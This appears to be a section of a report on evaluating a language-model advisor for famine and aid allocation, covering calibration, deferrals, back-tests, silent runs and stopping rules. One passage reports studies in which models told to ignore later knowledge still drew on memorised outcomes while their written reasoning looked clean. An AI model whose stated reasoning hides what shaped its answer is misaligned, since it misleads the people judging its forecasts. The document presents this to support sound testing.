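For most agencies, a separate confidence model is a better investment than retraining the language model. It can be a simple statistical model that uses the age of the last survey, the missing inputs and the reason for each gap to estimate how far off the main forecast may be. It works with a commercial language model that the agency can't retrain, and staff can update it when the reasons for gaps change. Ordinary software can then apply the agency's costs and choose the response, and the language model can explain it. Retraining makes more sense for a large organisation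 that can pool records from many countries, or for an AI company that wants its general-purpose models to handle missing data better.

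## Testing the advisor before and during use

An agency should test its advisor in four stages: on past crises, on regions and data sources hidden from it, alongside staff who don't see its advice, and then in limited use. It should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, because a disappointing score is easy to explain away afterwards.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
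|---|---|
| Error at each answer rate | Sort cases by the advisor's confidence, then find the error rate in the most confident 50%, 80% and 100% |
| Calibration by amount of data | Compare stated probabilities with outcomes, separately for surveyed and unsurveyed places |
| Missed deferrals | Count cases that the advisor answered wrongly and staff would have got right |
| Needless deferrals | Count cases that the advisor passed to staff who did no better than it would have |
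| Cost of the joint decision | Add up the harm from the final decisions, using the agency's own weights, and the cost of staff time |
| Time to decision | Measure from the arrival of the data to the final decision, including time spent waiting for replies |
| Errors by group | Repeat the other measures for displaced and settled families, remote and accessible districts, and so on |

An advisor's calibration should be checked separately for each type of case, because a large group of easy cases can hide a small group of bad ones. Suppose an advisor states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 judgements. If it is right in 765 of 900 cases with good data and 35 of 100 cases with poor data, it is right 80% of the time overall and appears well calibrated, even though it is right only 35% of the time when data are poor.

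| Cases | Number | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well surveyed | 900 | 80% | 82% |
| Unsurveyed | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 78.8% |

The pooled figure is off by only about one point and looks sound, but in unsurveyed places the advisor's 80% predictions are wrong half the time. The Brier score also needs to be calculated separately for surveyed and unsurveyed places. With 100 unsurveyed cases, the margin of error is about 10 points. With 20, it is about 22 points, so the test can detect a 30-point gap but not a 10-point one.

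The agency needs both the advisor's answer and an independent staff answer on every case to count missed and needless deferrals. Here is an invented set of 100 cases.

| Who was right | Advisor answered | Advisor deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 12 |
| Only the advisor | 12 | 3 |
| Only staff | 6 | 13 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

The advisor missed six deferrals and made 17 needless ones. The advisor alone would have been right 77 times and staff alone 81 times, but together they were right 87 times.

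Whether that is a success depends on which mistakes remain. Suppose the 13 joint mistakes were three missed crises and ten needless deliveries, while staff alone would have missed one crisis and made 18 needless deliveries. If a missed crisis counts as 10 and a needless delivery as 1, the joint mistakes total 40 and the mistakes of staff alone would have totaled 28, so the agency would have done better without the advisor.

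### Back-testing on past crises

A back-test shows what the advisor would have recommended on a past date, such as 1 April 2022. As with the training records, the advisor may use only what the agency knew at the time, without later corrections. Agencies that overwrite old figures can't run this test properly, so they should start saving dated copies now.

The model's settings also have to be chosen using earlier data. Machefer and colleagues moved a four-month test window forward through their records, each time training the model only on earlier records. They chose the settings using four-month windows within the training period, so the test results never influenced those choices.

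The back-test in *CERES* shows that a good score can mean little. CERES produces weekly 90-day forecasts for 43 countries. Its creator, Tom Danny Pedersen, tested it on four severe crises, including Somalia in July 2011 and South Sudan in February 2017, and it gave each an 89% to 96% chance of Phase 3 or worse. But Pedersen already knew about these crises when he chose the model's weights, and he picked the four because their data were most complete. The test also included only real crises, so a program that always predicted a crisis with 100% confidence would have scored perfectly. Pedersen calls the test a sanity check and says it provides no evidence of forecasting skill.

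A fair back-test includes calm seasons, near misses and places with poor records. It also compares the advisor with a forecast that repeats the last grade, and with human analysts' past projections. Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, found that FEWS NET's projections for 25 countries were about 84% accurate from 2009 to 2020. Accuracy depends heavily on how often conditions change, so the agency should score the advisor and the analysts on the same districts and dates.

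#### When a language model remembers what happened

In a back-test, a language model may be predicting a famine it has already read about. Telling it to forget what it read doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on events that their training data could have covered than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to war and famine.

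Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Nearly all the written reasoning looked free of later facts, and models with extra reasoning training had larger gaps than the others.

Some of that gap may be legitimate. A model knows more about the months just before its training data end, so it should forecast events near that date better even if it has never seen the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended. Four still did better on the older questions, a pattern auditors usually take as a sign of memory. They prove that back-test scores alone can't separate memory of outcomes from up-to-date knowledge.

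They also show why a faint memory matters. Suppose an honest forecast would give a 20% chance of a crisis that did happen. Its squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. If a vague memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls to 0.4² = 0.16. Half a memory has removed three-quarters of the error. In general, if memory moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth,

reduction in squared error = honest squared error × *w*(2 − *w*)

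The boost is largest for outcomes that were surprising and widely reported, as most well-known famines were. When Zhang and Stadie planted documents containing the outcomes in one of two otherwise matching models, that model's advantage grew with the number of documents and was largest on the hardest questions.

The safest back-test of a language model uses only crises that came after its training data ended. For a recent model, there may be few of these. An agency can test a separate statistical forecaster on older crises, provided it fits the forecaster only to earlier data. It can also back-test a language model trained on text up to a known year, like those in *DatedGPT* (2026), but the results would apply to that model and not to a commercial one.

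*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that web searches filtered by date can still return material from after the cutoff date. During a back-test, the advisor should therefore search a frozen collection of documents whose dates someone has checked.

### Hiding whole regions and data sources

Back-tests mostly cover places with good records. To imitate the hill district, testers have to hide an entire area's data from the model rather than a few random values.

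*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing a model that used phone and satellite data to find the poorest quarter of 13,985 small administrative divisions in Sri Lanka. The model found 83% of the poorest quarter when the researchers hid whole groups of neighbouring divisions, and about four percentage points more when they hid divisions at random. Guessing would find 25%. The model's errors were also about 11% larger in divisions that differed sharply in wealth from their neighbours, so a poor division among better-off ones may be especially easy to miss.

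Even the 83% may be too high. The model had seen the places next to the hidden groups, and these could be similar. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the part of the model that reads satellite images had learned from the hidden places. Testers should keep an area hidden at every step, including when they choose inputs and settings.

They also have to decide which measure of poverty to treat as the truth. Algama and colleagues used an index of household assets from the 2012 census, but found that it identified only 17 of the 25 districts that were poorest by estimated household spending. A model could match the index perfectly and still miss about a third of the districts the agency wants to find.

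Testers should hide data from an area that resembles the one where the agency will use the advisor. Kopp and colleagues spread their hidden states across Nigeria, so many of those states probably still had surveyed neighbours. Fighting often cuts off several adjoining districts at once, so testers should hide adjoining districts together. If the agency will use the advisor in a new country, they should hide whole countries, as in one of the tests in *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026).

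Next, testers should remove data sources from the hidden block in groups that fail together, as developers do when building training cases. They should then check whether the advisor flags, abstains or defers more often as it loses inputs. If it still makes firm recommendations with only rainfall data, it isn't ready for live data.

### Right once and right every time

A language model can also give different advice from the same table on different days. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 86%.

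The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. An advisor that reads tables may therefore be more reliable. But a ranking requires many judgments, and small error rates add up. If the advisor judges each district correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 60 districts right only about 16% of the time.

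Testers should run each case several times, changing the order of the districts and the wording of the request. A case passes only if the advice is right every time. In live use, the software can repeat close cases in the same way and, if the advice for a district changes, refer that district to a person.

### Running silently beside staff

In a silent run, the advisor receives live data and records its advice, but the staff making the decisions don't see it. They decide as usual and write down their own judgement on each case. Hospitals often test AI this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS system that ran in this "shadow mode" before radiologists could see its results.

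A silent run exposes problems that don't show up in tidy historical data, such as a price feed that arrives after the trucks have left. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model during this stage and recording how often data are missing and how often patients fall outside the group the model was built for. In aid allocation, the equivalent of such a patient would be a district whose data have a kind of gap that never appeared in training.

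Medicine has no standard for how long this stage should last. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide variation between silent trials and no formal guidance. In aid, the length will probably depend on how long it takes to collect enough unsurveyed cases. If a country grades 60 districts three times a year and a tenth have no recent survey each time, collecting 100 such cases would take more than five years, even if someone later learned the truth about every one. Several countries or agencies could pool their cases. Until there are enough, an agency should treat the advisor's performance in unsurveyed places as unproven and keep a person in charge of those decisions.

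Withholding the advisor's advice can do harm if it points to a probable famine that the staff plan leaves out. Someone outside the decision team should read the advice before each allocation and have the authority to raise the alarm. If that person does so, the agency can drop that case from the comparison.

Only live use, not a silent run, can test whether staff will understand a flag or make better decisions with it. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about workload and reporting time in pathology.

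### Limited use, with conditions for stopping

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, has tried limited use of AI in Signpost, a service that gives people in crises information and connects them with social workers. Signpost doesn't allocate aid, but the IRC faced a similar choice about when AI output could go out unchecked. In early pilots, the AI's answers met the quality standard about 75% of the time, and staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. Staff had to review the answers before sharing them because about a quarter fell short.

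The 75% comes from Signpost's quality framework, which covers whether an answer suits somebody in distress, addresses their concern, avoids harm and is honest about what the service can do. The team considered measuring accuracy separately but decided that these four criteria partly covered it, so the 75% isn't an accuracy rate. The figure is still a good reason for human review. However, the IRC's account omits the number of answers and how staff graded them, which makes the figure a poor guide to how another system would perform.

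In a 2025 plan, Signpost proposed trying an automated evaluation tool on a controlled share of real inquiries. An agency that uses software to grade its advisor should test that software too, because a biased grader could hide the errors that affect particular groups, which the agency is trying to find. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* reports that such tools scored English and Farsi answers differently under identical policies.

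An aid advisor should start with decisions that the agency can soon correct, such as extra rations in a few accessible districts, and a person should approve each decision. To test whether the advice helps, the agency can show it for a random half of the decisions and withhold it for the rest. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends comparing clinicians with and without AI on changed decisions, review time, further investigations and errors with serious consequences. The agency can compare its two sets of decisions in the same way.

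The agency should also agree in advance on what will make it stop. These limits are examples.

| What happens | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Staff find 11 or more serious errors in the first 60 checked decisions | Suspend the advisor and review every live recommendation |
| A district loses aid because its data are missing, and nobody approved the cut | Restore the aid that day and suspend the advisor |
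| Staff miss the deadline on more than a fifth of deferrals | Stop adding districts until more people can answer |
| A main data source stops or changes its method | Return to silent running |
| The supplier changes the language model | Repeat the earlier tests before using the new version |

The limit of 11 assumes that the agency will tolerate a 10% rate of serious error, or six in 60. An advisor with that error rate would reach the limit about 3% of the time, while one with a 25% rate would reach it about 90% of the time. A lower limit would catch a bad advisor sooner but stop more good ones. One named manager needs the authority to stop the advisor even if none of these limits has been reached.

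### A record that nobody can rewrite

Live use produces the best evidence about an advisor, but only if nobody can hide its failures. CERES has a good design for this, storing every forecast with its date and a unique identifier in a public record meant to prevent later editing or removal. Pedersen also chose the measures in advance, including a Brier score after 100 predictions and a full calibration chart after 500.

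The targets are less demanding than they seem. A system that covers 43 countries every week makes 100 predictions in under three weeks, and most of those nearly repeat earlier ones. If the IPC grades each country every three to six months, 43 countries provide only about 86 to 172 new outcomes a year. The agency should count outcomes rather than predictions when it decides whether a record is long enough.

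The founding paper for CERES leaves the model unproven, because it appeared in March 2026, before any of the live forecasts had come due. Pedersen founded the company that sells subscriptions to CERES, set the model's weights and chose the crises for the back-test. The paper discloses all of this and promises an outside review. An agency should wait for independently checked results.

As the paper states it, the scoring rule treats a missing IPC report as "no crisis", a flaw that matters more for places like the hill district. The rule counts a crisis only if the IPC reports Phase 3 or worse within 30 days of the target date. If nobody could grade a besieged country, a 90% forecast of crisis would get a penalty of 0.81 and a 10% forecast a penalty of 0.01. The record should have a third outcome, "unknown", for such cases.

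### Judging cases when nobody saw the outcome

The agency should follow up a random sample of the unknown cases before conditions change, rather than just leaving them out of the score. These cases include many of the abstentions and deferrals it most needs to judge.

Suppose the advisor abstained on 200 cases in which the default was no aid. Staff choose 40 at random, reach 32 and find ten in crisis. The crisis rate in the sample is then between 25% and 45%, depending on how many of the eight they couldn't reach are in crisis. Allowing for sampling error, the rate among all 200 could be as low as about 13%.

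The range is wide, but even its low end, 13%, is above the 9% cutoff for an agency that can't check first, so the advisor should have recommended aid with a flag in cases like these.

Where nobody can visit, evidence gathered later can help. Families who leave can describe what they ate, and surveyors can ask about deaths when a road reopens. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials in medicine use a more immediate outcome that correlates with the one of interest, and a rise in arrivals from a district could serve as that outcome in aid. But a siege can stop people from leaving, so few arrivals may mean either that a district is safe or that its people are trapped. Surveys after a siege also miss families in which everybody died. The agency should therefore use such evidence only to narrow the bounds.

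### When no aid means no data

An advisor's recommendations affect which data it gets next. Suppose two districts both have 30% of households in need, but chance errors in last month's surveys put one at 33% and the other at 27%. The convoy goes to the first, and the staff who travel with it interview families there. The second district's estimate stays at 27%. If its true figure rises to 45%, the agency doesn't find out, and convoys keep going to the first district as long as its estimate is above 27%. The advisor's measured accuracy may still look high, because the agency checks it only where the convoys go.

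Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, reports a related problem from crisis-forecasting projects. In several instances, the places with the weakest data were among the most vulnerable, and the models sometimes showed lower risk there than conditions on the ground suggested. Analysts responded by flagging those places for closer review. Utkar gives no figures and works for Omdena, which runs such projects, but admitting this problem does little to promote the company.

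Retraining can make the feedback loop worse. Pedersen plans to refit CERES's weights to its archive of outcomes. If the archive records unreported crises as "no crisis", refitting could lower CERES's risk estimates for places surveyors can't reach.

To break the loop, an agency should send some survey teams to places the advisor ranks low. If 20 districts receive no aid and two teams are available each month, the agency can reach every accessible district within ten months by working through the list in random order. If it instead drew two names from all 20 each month, each district would have a 28% chance of going a year without a visit. Where teams can't enter, the agency needs to use phone calls, interviews with people who have left, or a trial delivery by local partners.

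Aid can also make a correct warning look false. If the advisor warns of a crisis, food arrives and hunger falls, the final survey will show no crisis. The agency should record what it delivered and when, and interview a sample of families as the food arrives, before it changes what they eat. Otherwise a model retrained on the results could predict no crisis when the same warning signs appear again.

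### Who answers for the results

Humanitarian guidance is more helpful on responsibility than on how well an advisor must perform in testing. According to Vinck and Pham, the International Committee of the Red Cross bases its AI policy on principles such as precaution, doing no harm, transparency and accountability. Vinck and Pham think ethical guidance and after-the-fact checks give weak protection on their own. They want enforceable legal duties covering how agencies keep and delete data, who has access, and how agencies respond when something goes wrong. Their article is expert comment, and neither it nor the committee's policy binds other agencies.

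Staff can also test the condition that people must be able to appeal and that somebody must have clear power to reverse a decision. Before live use, they could file 20 mock appeals, some by phone and some through a village committee, and count how many reach a person who can change the decision before the next distribution. If rations go out monthly and an appeal about a missing household takes three months, the household misses three rations before anybody corrects the mistake.

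Button (2026), writing for FEWS NET in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, argues that AI can't replace local expertise or accountability. FEWS NET has an interest in that conclusion, but an agency still can't hold software responsible for a missed famine. The person who approves the advisor for live use should therefore sign the test results, including those for the groups and districts where it did badly, and the agency should publish them in a form that doesn't put staff or communities at risk.
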